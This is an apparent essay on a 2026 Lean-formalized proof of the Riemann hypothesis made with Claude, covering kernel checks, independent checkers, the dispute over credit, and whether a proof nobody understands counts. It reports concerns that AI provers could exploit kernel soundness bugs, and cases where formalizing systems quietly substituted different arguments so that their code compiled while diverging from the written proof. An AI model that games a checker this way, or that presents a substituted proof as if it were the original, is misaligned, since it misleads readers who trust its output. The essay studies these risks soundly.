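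Other theorems are much harder to read. AxiomMath recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Xena, understanding the statement takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If someone had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof should have failed. But a successful proof doesn't rule out an error that makes the theorem easier to prove.

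### Compiling 175,187 files

To compile a Lean file, a computer runs its tactics and passes the resulting proof to the kernel. A file that uses results from other files can be compiled only after them. Very large projects can be difficult to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine soon ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

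Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files of the RH proof at MIT without errors, finishing at 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Rubinstein did the same on computers at the University of Waterloo and also scanned the source files for anything that might introduce an unproved assumption. By the next day, dozens of people had reported success.

Sutherland also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the proof with the official copies and found them identical, byte for byte. The twenty lines stating RH rely on Mathlib's definitions, so an altered definition of the zeta function in the release would have changed their meaning without changing their text.

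Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so Claude helped check a proof it had helped find. This would be a serious weakness if readers had to rely on an agent's report, but they published their logs and what others need to repeat the checks. The people who compiled the code separately all got the same exported proof.

This export is a 61.6-gigabyte text file, or 7.7 gigabytes compressed. It contains the full proof in the kernel's simple language, without tactics or other programs. A Lean source file can run arbitrary code while it compiles, so Buzzard put the Fermat proof in a sandbox before he tried it. A checker only reads the export, which can't run any code.

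Once the export exists, the source files are no longer needed to check that RH is true. Compiling them serves mainly to produce the export and confirm that it comes from the release.

### Comparing the theorem with the statement

The final theorem in the release is named `riemannHypothesis` and has type `RiemannHypothesis`. That isn't enough to answer the third question, because different files can define the same name differently, and Lean lets people change its notation so much that a familiar-looking line can mean something else.

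Members of the community therefore wrote a separate file, called the challenge, which imports only Mathlib and states the five theorems, with `sorry`, Lean's temporary placeholder, in place of each proof. The program Comparator then compares each theorem in the challenge with the theorem of the same name in the release, including every definition they depend on. According to Reservoir, the directory of Lean packages, any proof Comparator accepts proves the same statement as the challenge, uses only permitted axioms and has passed Lean's kernel. This guarantee assumes that the sandbox works and that the kernel has no relevant bug.

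Joachim Breitner's checker con-leche has its own version of this comparison. Sutherland ran it on the day of the release, and it accepted all five theorems. The challenge contains 51,692 declarations (definitions, theorems and axioms), which underlie twenty lines of text. Nearly all of this is ordinary material that mathematicians already use Mathlib for every day.

Sutherland found 15 axioms in the whole environment, all from Lean's own core library. The five theorems depend on only three of them, the standard ones that Schiller also found.

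### Several programs, one proof

Because any one kernel can have bugs, Sutherland ran the proof through several. Here is how far he had got by 22:05 UTC on 20 November:

| Checker | Author and language | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Lean's developers, C++ | Each compiled file | Accepted all 175,187 |
| Official kernel | Lean's developers, C++ | The export | Still running |
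| nanoda | Chris Bailey, Rust | The export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro, Lean | Each compiled file | Accepted all 175,187 |
| con-leche | Claude, supervised by Breitner, Lean | The export | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |

Con-leche checked 1,468,418 declarations at about 7,500 a second. In Rubinstein's run at Waterloo, nanoda checked 1,484,729 and found no errors. The official kernel was slow to check the exported file because it uses only one thread, but it had accepted the file by the time the communities published their certificate the next afternoon.

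Five files at first exceeded lean4lean's default limit on the number of steps, but passed when Sutherland raised it. The copies of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, that came with Lean declined to give a verdict because they did not yet support a kind of definition used in the proof. A newer con-leche did support it, and the certificate lists both con-leche and con-ron among the programs that accepted the proof. Declining is the right response to an unfamiliar definition, since accepting a proof without being able to check it could let a false one through.

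Lean4lean follows the design of the official kernel closely, so it can contain the same mistakes. Agreement between nanoda and the official kernel is stronger evidence that the proof is correct, because Bailey wrote nanoda separately in another programming language.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

This system had worked well for years, and people had found very few soundness bugs, which are bugs that could make a kernel accept a false theorem. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding them. In July the official kernel accepted a false proof (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report. An outdated copy of nanoda had also accepted the proof, because of a different bug that had been fixed a week earlier.

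De Moura concluded that independent kernels still protect users, since it took two separate bugs to defeat both. He added that people need current versions. Afterward Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped search the official kernel with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity. The search found several more programming mistakes, all of which Nanoda caught and Lean's developers fixed.

It was an awkward time to rely on Lean, because AI models were writing longer and longer proofs and might also exploit such bugs instead of finding a valid proof. Breitner calls this a theoretical concern and has seen no agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless explicitly asked to. For RH, any false step would also have had to get past current versions of several programs at once.

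But no number of independent checkers could rule out an inconsistency in Lean's logic, because they all implement it. If Lean's rules allowed someone to derive a contradiction, every correctly written kernel would accept the derivation.

### A checker with its own proof

Breitner's answer was a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. He works at the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, and started on the problem with Claude at the end of July 2026.

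His first design justified each step of each proof in set theory while checking it. For example, if the checker concluded that an object e has type t, it also proved that the set representing e is a member of the set representing t. This worked for a large part of Mathlib but required too much extra bookkeeping to be practical. Con-leche avoids this bookkeeping because its proof covers every possible input in advance.

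The method relies on Carneiro's earlier translation of Lean into set theory. Each type becomes a set. A true statement becomes a set with one element, a false statement becomes the empty set, and a proof must become an element of its statement's set. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026), the theorem about con-leche is that any collection of declarations the program accepts can be translated consistently in this way.

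If con-leche accepted a proof of 0 = 1, the translation would turn that proof into an element of the empty set, which has no elements. So con-leche cannot accept such a proof unless set theory is contradictory. Con-leche did accept the proof of RH, so by the same reasoning the set that represents RH has an element, and RH is true in set theory.

The communities mean this assumption when they describe con-leche's guarantee as holding "relative to set theory". Some assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Set theory is a natural choice because mathematicians have used it for a century. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, traces both set theory's axioms and type theory, on which Lean is based, to the crisis caused by a paradox Bertrand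 Russell found in 1901. The set of all sets that are not elements of themselves would be an element of itself if and only if it weren't. Ernst Zermelo's axioms prevent anyone from forming this set, while in type theory one can't even write down its definition. A contradiction in the set theory behind con-leche would also affect much of the mathematics done without Lean.

Lean's official kernel also checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in the kernel could in principle have let through errors in both that proof and the proof about the zeta function. But it is very unlikely that one bug affected proofs on such different subjects and that nanoda missed the errors too.

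A better reason for caution is that Claude wrote both the code for the proof of RH and con-leche, one of the checkers that accepted it. Claude also wrote the proof that con-leche is sound, and did all its work on con-leche under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Breitner. This overlap would need careful study if con-leche were the only checker to have accepted the proof of RH, but Bailey's nanoda doesn't have this problem.

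The theorem about con-leche applies to the source code that Breitner and Claude wrote. Lean's compiler has to translate that code into machine instructions before it can run, and the compiler or the routines for handling large numbers may contain mistakes. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a separate compiler. He then used Aeneas, a tool for proving things about Rust programs in Lean, to show that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. To go unnoticed, a compiler bug would now have to occur in both languages and have the same effect.

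Despite all this protection, con-leche checks Mathlib with about 30 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel. Anyone with Sutherland's export and about 50 gigabytes of memory can use con-leche to repeat the check of RH without compiling any of the release.

### When the Lean proof is a different proof

When a paper comes with a Lean proof, Lean has often checked only the theorem, not the argument in the paper. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a case in which nobody noticed the difference at first. ChatGPT had drafted a proof, and Harmonic's system Aristotle had turned it into Lean. The paper's authors later found a gap in the draft, which relied on a rule that was supposed to assign a different output to every input but sometimes gave two inputs the same output.

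They were confused, because Lean had already accepted the proof. They had to translate the Lean code back into ordinary language to discover that Aristotle had replaced the faulty rule with a slightly different one that worked. The published paper uses Aristotle's version. The theorem was correct, but if they had published ChatGPT's draft with the Lean code next to it, readers would have had good reason to trust a faulty argument.

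Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. One step in the written proof shows that two solutions of the equations with the same starting data must be the same. Let w be the difference between their velocities. To show that w is zero, one needs a limit on the effect of pressure near the edge of a large ball of radius R. The written proof gives the limit

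(C/R) × [(B + 1) × √B + B^(3/4) / R^(3/4)]

where C is a constant and B measures the size of w. The Lean code instead proves

C × [(√B + 1) × (A/R + 1/R²) + B^(3/4) / R^(7/4)]

where A measures how quickly w changes from place to place. The last terms are the same once one multiplies out the 1/R. The rest is different, and one can't recover the first limit from the second, because A may be large even when B is small.

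The two versions also have different proofs. The written proof cites a published theorem about operations called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof uses a simpler fact about them that is easy to derive from scratch, and compensates with an extra derivative, which is where A comes from. A person formalizing the paper might well have made the same choice, to avoid formalizing the published theorem first. The written estimate may be correct, but Lean has not checked it.

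Bastounis and colleagues explain why this is likely to keep happening. An AI system that formalizes a paper typically starts with the formal statement and uses the written proof as a guide, revising its code until Lean accepts it. The system isn't rewarded for following the paper, and if the written argument is wrong, it must use a different one to produce code that compiles.

They also prove a much more general result, that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop, and no program can solve it in every case. The ambiguities are hard to resolve because of phrases such as "the smallest even number above 2 that is not a sum of two primes", which describes a number only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

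This theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because it rules out only a translator that is right about every possible text. It gives little indication of how often real papers contain sentences like that, and it also applies to human translators if they can do no more than a computer. The Navier–Stokes example better shows what goes wrong in practice. It also suggests that AI can help. When Bastounis and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about that estimate, the model described the mismatch in about three minutes.

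When the communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, there was no written proof that could differ from the code, because Alpöge had released only a four-page announcement with it. This became a problem only with the later explanations, since Lean's check of the release does not verify Rubinstein's guide or Liu's 700 pages, even where they describe the same steps.

Someone could ask an AI system to formalize Liu's proof as well. But Lean has already accepted a proof of the same theorem, and a system that couldn't formalize one of Liu's steps could copy what it needed from that proof. The code would compile, the statement would match and every kernel would accept the proof. A mathematician would still have to compare the code with Liu's text, one lemma at a time, to find out whether Liu's argument is correct.

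## How much of the work was human

The main evidence for how Alpöge and Claude divided the work is Alpöge's own account, since the November checks gave no information about it. A useful comparison is an earlier attempt on RH at the same company, in August 2026, in which the person in charge was not a mathematician and left the mathematics to Claude.

### A scale of assistance

People can contribute to a machine's proof in very different ways:

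| Level | What the person does | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Has the idea and specifies the procedure | Carries it out | Turing's 1950 search for a counterexample to RH |
| Filling in | Supplies a sketch of the argument | Works out the details | Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which followed a published one |
| Steering | Chooses the approach and redirects the search | Supplies ideas as well as details | Alpöge and Claude's proof of RH |
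| Setting the problem | States the question | Finds the argument | OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture |

The scale measures who supplied the mathematics. Someone who pays for the computers, decides when to stop and checks the result may still have contributed no mathematics beyond setting the problem. A long project can move from one level to another, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to have done.

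### Claude's attempt in August

Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic but is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at RH. According to Anthropic, Claude came up with 650 ideas in its first session, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again. This time Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model with their own tasks. They wrote hundreds of Python scripts and ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. They proved that at least 67.2% of the nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, which falls short of proving RH but improves on the previous record of 41.6%.

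The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. Most of these went into the search, according to *Anthropic Searched the Riemann Hypothesis Using 31M Output Tokens*, a blog analysis of the files Anthropic published. Claude kept a ledger of 106 failed ideas that had some useful content, recording why each had failed and what would make it worth reopening. One leftover result that looked useless at first filled a gap in a new argument 12 hours later.

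The argument starts from a formula of André Weil's that assigns a number to each function of a certain kind by adding up contributions from the zeros. A zero on the critical line contributes a square, u², which is never negative. A pair of mirror-image zeros off the line contributes a multiple of a product uv, which can have either sign, because

4uv = (u + v)² − (u − v)²

Each zero on the line gives one positive direction, and each pair of zeros off the line gives one positive and one negative. Earlier approaches required every term to be positive, and they stalled. Claude allowed mixed signs and counted the positive directions.

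A simplified example with 1,200 zeros shows why counting helps. The formula has a strength in each direction, which may be negative. Suppose the strengths add up to 1,200 and their squares to 1,600, the ratio given by a 1973 technique of Hugh Montgomery's. If k of the strengths are positive, those k add up to at least 1,200, so their squares add up to at least 1,200²/k. That can't be more than 1,600, so k is at least 900. If 600 zeros are on the line and 300 pairs are off it, there are at most 900 positive directions. With fewer zeros on the line there would be fewer than 900, so at least half the zeros must be on it. One of Claude's subagents also reached one half. Another reached two thirds, and further adjustments raised the share to about 67.25%.

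The result was less original than the jump from 41.6% suggests. Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh had already reached 67.25% by assuming that all the zeros lie in a narrow strip around the line. Claude removed that assumption by combining their work and a related paper by Aryan with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. This was still a real contribution. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude seemed to have supplied one.

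Claude had subagents try to find flaws in the proof before any mathematician saw it. One found an error and suggested a repair. Others looked for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch and searched 54 papers to see whether it was already known. Claude then wrote a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another mathematician at Anthropic, did so and wrote a shorter account for experts. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice. Eric Easley, another Anthropic employee, worked with Claude on a Lean version of the proof, which passed Comparator.

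People therefore did a lot of checking but contributed almost nothing to the discovery. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks these helped, because Claude had doubted it could make progress. Persistence after 650 failures matters, and here it came from a person, but a ten-line program could send the same messages. Sumner's contribution on the scale above was therefore setting the problem.

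The attempt also shows that this level of help was far from enough to prove RH at the time. Maynard saw "no pathway" from these methods to the hypothesis. Even a share of 100% would not have been enough, because it would still allow infinitely many exceptions. For example, the share of whole numbers up to x that are not perfect squares tends to 100% as x grows, yet there are infinitely many squares.

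### Who did what in the autumn

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took about six weeks, by Alpöge's timeline. According to the Chinese profile *用Claude证明黎曼猜想的90后数学家，收到了致命威胁* (听雨, 2026), he usually chooses a problem and sends a group of Claude agents in directions he picks. He shows any progress to a few experts he trusts and changes course in response. Sometimes the agents produce thousands of pages that even specialists can't follow, and he has another language model turn them into something colleagues can discuss.

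This is steering, but his statements about RH suggest that his role shrank as the work went on:

| Part of the work | What Alpöge reports | Who led |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | He had planned to work on RH since he was a student | Alpöge |
| Guiding analogy | He combined two ideas in a simpler setting and "guided us to the right situation" | Alpöge |
| Technical ideas | Claude suggested the length of the chain of theta lifts, one of dozens of surprises | Increasingly Claude |
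| Proof | He has not yet mastered much of the mathematics | Claude |
| Formalization | "Claude and I" did it | Almost certainly Claude |

The choice of problem is the easiest human contribution to document. In 2014, when Alpöge was 22, he told a Turkish television channel that he dreamed of solving the Riemann hypothesis. He writes that as a student he tried to learn every tool he might one day need for it.

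One starting point for the proof came from the AI of a rival company, OpenAI. The guiding analogy was with Sergei Stepanov's proof for curves, and Alpöge writes that he recognized one of OpenAI's recent arguments as Stepanov's method without the higher-order zeros. Mowshowitz traces the first entry in the timeline to OpenAI's release of 6 October. Alpöge became convinced that RH would be proved once he had a new proof of the theorems of Weil and Deligne, which the timeline places around 19 October.

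听雨 reproduces all 20 entries in the timeline, eight of which are dated Sunday 15 November. Those eight cover technical ideas including the chain of theta lifts, its length, the divisibility of the lifted forms and the lower bound. According to one of them, the method would have stopped at 2/3, apparently meaning a bound of about X^(2/3) where RH needs about √X, so the analogy alone would not have been enough. These entries fit Alpöge's statement that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. However, Claude compiled the timeline by searching old records, and a date may show when somebody wrote an idea down rather than when it first came up.

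Some entries began as Alpöge's vague intuitions, which Claude worked out, and in others Claude was the expert, but Alpöge doesn't mark which are which.

Even without his testimony, it is clear that a machine wrote the code, because 17 million lines in six weeks is an average of more than 400,000 a day.

His account has an obvious weakness as evidence, since he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude and benefits from praise of it. He released the proof the day after a stock market debut that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). He writes that a cynical reading of the timing would be false. His praise for Claude is more believable because it reduces his own credit for a famous theorem.

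Other people helped too. Alpöge thanks 17 by name, among them Sumner, Furman and the number theorist Peter Sarnak, but does not explain what each of them did.

### The dispute over credit

ABC News credited the proof to a mathematician "with the help of" an AI tool. On social media, some people congratulated Alpöge, some called him a thief, and one wrote that Claude had proved the hypothesis while he merely pulled the trigger. A week after the release, Alpöge said he had received death threats.

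Marcus argues that Alpöge's guidance was essential and points out that Alpöge didn't just type "Solve Riemann" and wait for the answer. Sumner had done almost exactly that in August, and it had failed. Marcus also quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who said that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time". Quanta Magazine judged that this proof, unlike other recent results from AI, seemed to need the expertise of the person guiding it. According to 听雨, Scientific American went further and called Alpöge the most important link in the process.

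OpenAI's October papers are better evidence for this view than general impressions of Alpöge's talent. Every number theorist could read them from 6 October on, and OpenAI also had a powerful model of its own, but only Alpöge is known to have turned one of the papers into a proof of RH. However, few other number theorists had access to Anthropic's internal models, so his insight was not his only advantage.

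Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. He compares it to Move 37, a move AlphaGo made in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake. The comparison fits Claude's suggestion about the length of the chain better than the whole proof, because no human guided AlphaGo during the game.

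Even if Alpöge steered the work, he may only have brought the date forward. Claude had found a new idea about the zeta function in August without any mathematical guidance. By mid-October OpenAI had a paper, signed only with the company's name, that proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, as a headline in Quanta Magazine put it. This weaker statement says that some fixed strip just to the left of the line with real part 1 contains no zeros. If models were getting that far by themselves, a proof of the full hypothesis might have followed within months.

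Terence Tao's remarks before the proof can support either side. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes him as saying in March that RH would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Language models are good at making connections, and the August result came from joining two lines of research. But in the autumn Alpöge noticed the connection with Stepanov, and Claude extended it into a part of number theory that Alpöge hardly knew.

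Tao would also prefer people to care less about the question. In a lecture that summer, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), he argued that mathematicians should put less weight on being "first" to solve a problem and more on explaining and refining proofs. In a later interview he said that mathematics was leaving its "heroic age" for an industrial one. His view is sensible as a way to reward mathematicians, but it doesn't help settle a bet about who came first.

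### What would decide it

The August and autumn attempts involved the same company and the same problem with a different person in charge, but they differed in too many other ways to show how much that person mattered. Alpöge had three more months of improvements to the models, six weeks instead of 54 hours, and OpenAI's October papers. He also had far more computation. At the rate of Claude's formal proof of Fermat's theorem, just writing out the proof of RH would have taken nearly eight billion tokens, about 250 times what Sumner used in total.

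A rerun by people who know no number theory would be a better test. The model would have to date from before 20 November and have no internet access, so that the proof could not influence it. Several runs would be needed, because a single failure could be bad luck. In a similar test on an easier problem, the sum-product conjecture, a public model repeated the human disproof in seven of eight trials.

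If the runs failed, the experimenters could add Alpöge's contributions one at a time, such as the advice to imitate Stepanov, the new proof of Weil's theorem, or the choice of prime sum. This would roughly measure what he added. If the model needed ten of Tim Gowers's yes-or-no hints, a large company might afford to try all the alternatives, and Alpöge would have saved time and money. If it needed fifty, there would be about 10¹⁵ possibilities, and he would have been indispensable with the technology of 2026.

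Nobody seems to have reported such a test yet. The model is internal, so only Anthropic could run the test properly, and the company has an interest in the answer. Publishing the conversations between Alpöge and Claude would be easier and would at least show who proposed what. Anthropic released detailed transcripts of the August attempt, including the failures. For the autumn, outsiders have mainly a timeline and a four-page announcement, which an expert told Quanta Magazine "reads like it was written by an insane person".

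### Borrowed mathematics

Another argument is that humans deserve the credit however little Alpöge did, because Claude learned its mathematics from them. Marcus adds that the solution depended on Lean and on Mathlib, which hundreds or even thousands of people spent years building. His main concern is whether AI can do as well in fields such as medicine, which have nothing like Mathlib. His point is a good one on that question, but it is less convincing as an argument about who proved RH.

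Mathlib provided the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and the foundations for the code, and it probably helped Claude test ideas. The proof doesn't depend on Mathlib, as Liu's prose version shows. And in August, Claude tested its ideas mainly with numerical experiments and reviews by other agents.

Claude owes much more to the mathematical literature written by humans, but Alpöge relies on it too. If that disqualified Claude, no computer could have won the bet. The literature is also no longer entirely human, since one of the ideas behind the proof came from OpenAI's model.

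The argument does hold as a matter of degree, because the more of a proof has already been published, the less credit is due to whoever completes it. The August result therefore deserves less credit, since four mathematicians had already obtained the same number under one extra assumption. No published argument of this kind had come comparably close to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

### Applying the three readings

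If the winner is whoever supplied the decisive ideas, Alpöge and Claude shared the victory on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude knew where to look because of Alpöge's analogy, but the analogy would not have produced a proof without the long chain of theta lifts. Claude probably supplied more of the ideas, though the analogy was still necessary. To name a single winner, a bettor would have to decide which kind of idea counts for more.

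If the machine must work without expert guidance, it did not win, and a successful rerun by beginners would not change who proved the hypothesis first.

Claude's claim to credit is strongest if the test is whether a human could have found the proof at the time without Claude. Alpöge had little experience with the automorphic forms that the proof relies on. Specialists in these forms had not found the argument, and Masullo's draft lacks its central step, so it is hard to name anyone who was about to succeed.

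The results are nearly reversed for the August theorem. Claude supplied the new idea and had no expert guidance, but people could probably have found the proof without Claude, since they were one assumption away. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine soon reached the same result by a more intuitive route and went further, according to Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis*. He compared Claude to heavy machinery that digs up a treasure at an archaeological site, where people would dig slowly to learn how the treasure got there.

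## Whether a proof nobody yet understands settles the question

When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of RH on 21 November, nobody could explain from beginning to end why the hypothesis was true. Some critics therefore deny that anyone has proved it yet. If they are right, it is too early to ask whether a human or a machine proved it first.

Mathematicians want a proof, among other things, to establish that a theorem is true, explain why it is true, and provide methods that work on other problems. A proof can do one of these without the others. The computer proof about Pythagorean triples gives certainty but very little explanation, because most of it consists of billions of separate cases. Stepanov's 1969 argument about curves was valuable for its method, which Alpöge and Claude imitated in 2026, but it added no certainty because Weil had proved the same bounds in the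 1940s.

### How far people had digested it

On the day of the release, Tao (2026) listed three new results, from most to least "digested", in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had worked on all three results, with heavy use of AI.

A theorem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, ranked highest. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had shown that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time even if no outside force acts on it. They had written a readable proof and formalized it in Lean. A similar result by Alpöge and Buckmaster for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, ranked second. Williams describes it as stronger than the solution OpenAI had released in September. According to Torres, the written account was readable but incomplete. The proof of GRH ranked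 last because it existed only as Lean code. At first glance, Tao thought it drew on much of arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body of theorems and conjectures that connects number theory with automorphic forms.

A proof that is easier to follow isn't necessarily more certain. A mathematician could follow more of the Navier–Stokes account than of the GRH code, but the account was unfinished and the code had no gaps.

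Experts can also come to understand a proof quickly. OpenAI released its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October, and human experts had worked through it by the 19th, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). One mathematician called the implications "staggering".

### The case against calling it a proof

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be intelligible and that people must be able to share its ideas. Applied to the release, the argument runs roughly as follows:

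1. A proof must convince people by letting them understand why the theorem is true.
2. No person understands the proof of RH.
3. The release is therefore only a certificate that RH is true.

De Toffoli and Duede defend the first premise by pointing out that a proof gives a reader reasons that don't rest on anyone's word. They concede that mathematicians often trust colleagues in other fields, and that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes. But in principle a reader can check a proof without relying on anyone else. Someone who accepts RH because of the November checks is trusting the people who ran them and the programs they used.

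This defense combines two requirements: that a reader can check the proof without trusting anyone, and that a reader can understand its ideas. The Lean code meets the first in principle, and the only obstacle is its length. At one minute per line, the original 17 million lines would take about 140 years of full-time work to read, and the roughly 300,000 lines of Sernau's readable edition would take two and a half. Even a reader who finished it might have no idea why RH is true, so the critics' real objection must be that the ideas are missing.

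Liu wrote out a complete proof in ordinary prose at the end of November. If an argument is a proof only once people grasp its ideas, then the release was not a proof, and Liu may have been the first to prove RH, by explaining an argument that Alpöge and Claude had already found. Mathematicians do not normally assign credit this way. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's problems, in three terse papers in 2002 and 2003. Other people needed several years and hundreds of pages to work out the details, but mathematicians credit Perelman with the proof.

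But Perelman understood his own argument, whereas Alpöge says he has not yet mastered much of the mathematics in his. The usual precedents for computer proofs differ from the RH proof in the same way. Mathematicians largely came to accept the four-color theorem long before anyone simplified its proof, and a journal published the proof of the Kepler conjecture although the referees could not fully certify it. In both cases people had devised the strategy and could explain it, and only the calculations were too long to follow. These precedents show that mathematicians will accept a proof with details nobody can check by hand, but they are weaker evidence that mathematicians should accept one when nobody has grasped its main ideas.

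The second premise was true on 20 November but has become less so. Some parts of the argument, such as the final deduction from Landau's theorem, were clear almost at once. By 22 November Rubinstein had added to his guide a list of the published results that the Lean code uses and a list of what he still had to write up. Specialists now also have Liu's version. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. If the critics are right, RH will become proved at some point in those years, with no change to the code and no identifiable date.

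"Certificate" is a misleading word for the release. A certificate usually attests to something found elsewhere, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' statement does for the code. The code itself contains every inference from the axioms to the theorem. Williams notes that the proof could be wrong only if all the programs that checked it had failed. De Toffoli and Duede reply that formal proofs do not rule out error. That is true of prose proofs as well, and people make far more mistakes in reading 700 pages than these programs have made in years of use.

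De Toffoli and Duede's earlier essay (2026, *After Math*) quotes Buckmaster as calling OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Deep Blue's victory counted whether or not anyone could explain its moves, because the rules of chess recognize only the result of a match. Mathematicians, by contrast, mostly want to know why a theorem is true. But someone who asks whether RH has been proved may only want to know whether it is true beyond reasonable doubt, and the release answers that.

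### Announcing first and explaining later

De Toffoli and Duede also object to AI companies announcing results before other mathematicians could review them. Alpöge's defense is that he had nothing readable to publish. He wrote in his announcement that a prose version had passed 250,000 pages and that posting such "slop" would be inappropriate. Three days later he admitted that the figure was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the true length as about 60,000 pages. The joke was a poor idea in an announcement that people had to take on trust for a day, but his defense still holds at the true length. Reading that much prose at 50 pages a day would take more than three years, and no program could have checked it. His readable proof for the Euler equations also suggests that he doesn't avoid prose on principle.

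Review before publication protects readers from false claims and gives authors time to explain their work clearly. For RH, the Lean checks provided that protection in a day, while experts would normally need months or years for a problem this hard, as TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) points out. Alpöge left the explanation unfinished, although he has promised a proper account. Other people, notably Sernau's group and Liu, did much of the explaining within about ten days. They could not have started if Alpöge had withheld the code until he understood it.

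His choice may still do less visible harm. In early September, a few days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated answer could contaminate that problem "as a source of further advances". Engineers and forecasters already simulate fluids well, so the answer would not change much in practice. Tao valued the problem because work on it was producing new mathematics, and he had hoped that AI would help people solve it and prepare the next advances. An answer that nobody understands takes away the reason a famous open problem gives people to develop new methods, without providing those methods.

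The same worry applies to RH, since any exception would have been too high up to affect the primes people can compute with. The method seems to have survived so far, and Liu and AxiomMath have already used it to extend the result. It is too early to know whether mathematicians will also learn something from the proof that is useful for quite different problems.

### The million-dollar prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute has the most formal procedure for deciding when someone has solved RH. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its board approved in 2018, sets these conditions:

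- A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute must publish the solution.
- At least two years must pass after that, during which the solution survives rigorous examination.
- Mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. As evidence, the institute may consider articles, conferences and awards.
- The solution must answer the question in the official description of the problem.

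If the institute then decides the solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field. The process is confidential, and the institute does not have to explain its decision.

An archive of code on Alpöge's website does not meet the first condition. The institute may relax its requirements for a publication, including refereeing, if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. It could argue that a Lean check is better than such advice. But even if it treated the release as a publication, it could not award the prize before 20 November 2028. If it waits for a journal article, the two-year period has not begun.

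The rules don't mention AI or formal proof. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, told the BBC that they predate the age of AI, according to Globes (2026). In its statement of 4 December, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute calls the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and expects an arduous journey to "rigorous human understanding". It considers the principles behind the rules still valid and says they concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

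The 2018 rules require acceptance but do not specify what it must be based on. This hardly matters for a proof in prose, because mathematicians accept such a proof when enough experts have understood it. But they could accept a proof verified in Lean without understanding it. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine predicted on the day of the release that mathematicians would probably accept a verified proof before anyone understood it, as Torres reports. If Kakaes is right, RH could satisfy the wording of the rules but not the institute's reading of them. The institute's reading will prevail because it has sole discretion, though the difference may disappear if experts understand the proof by 2028.

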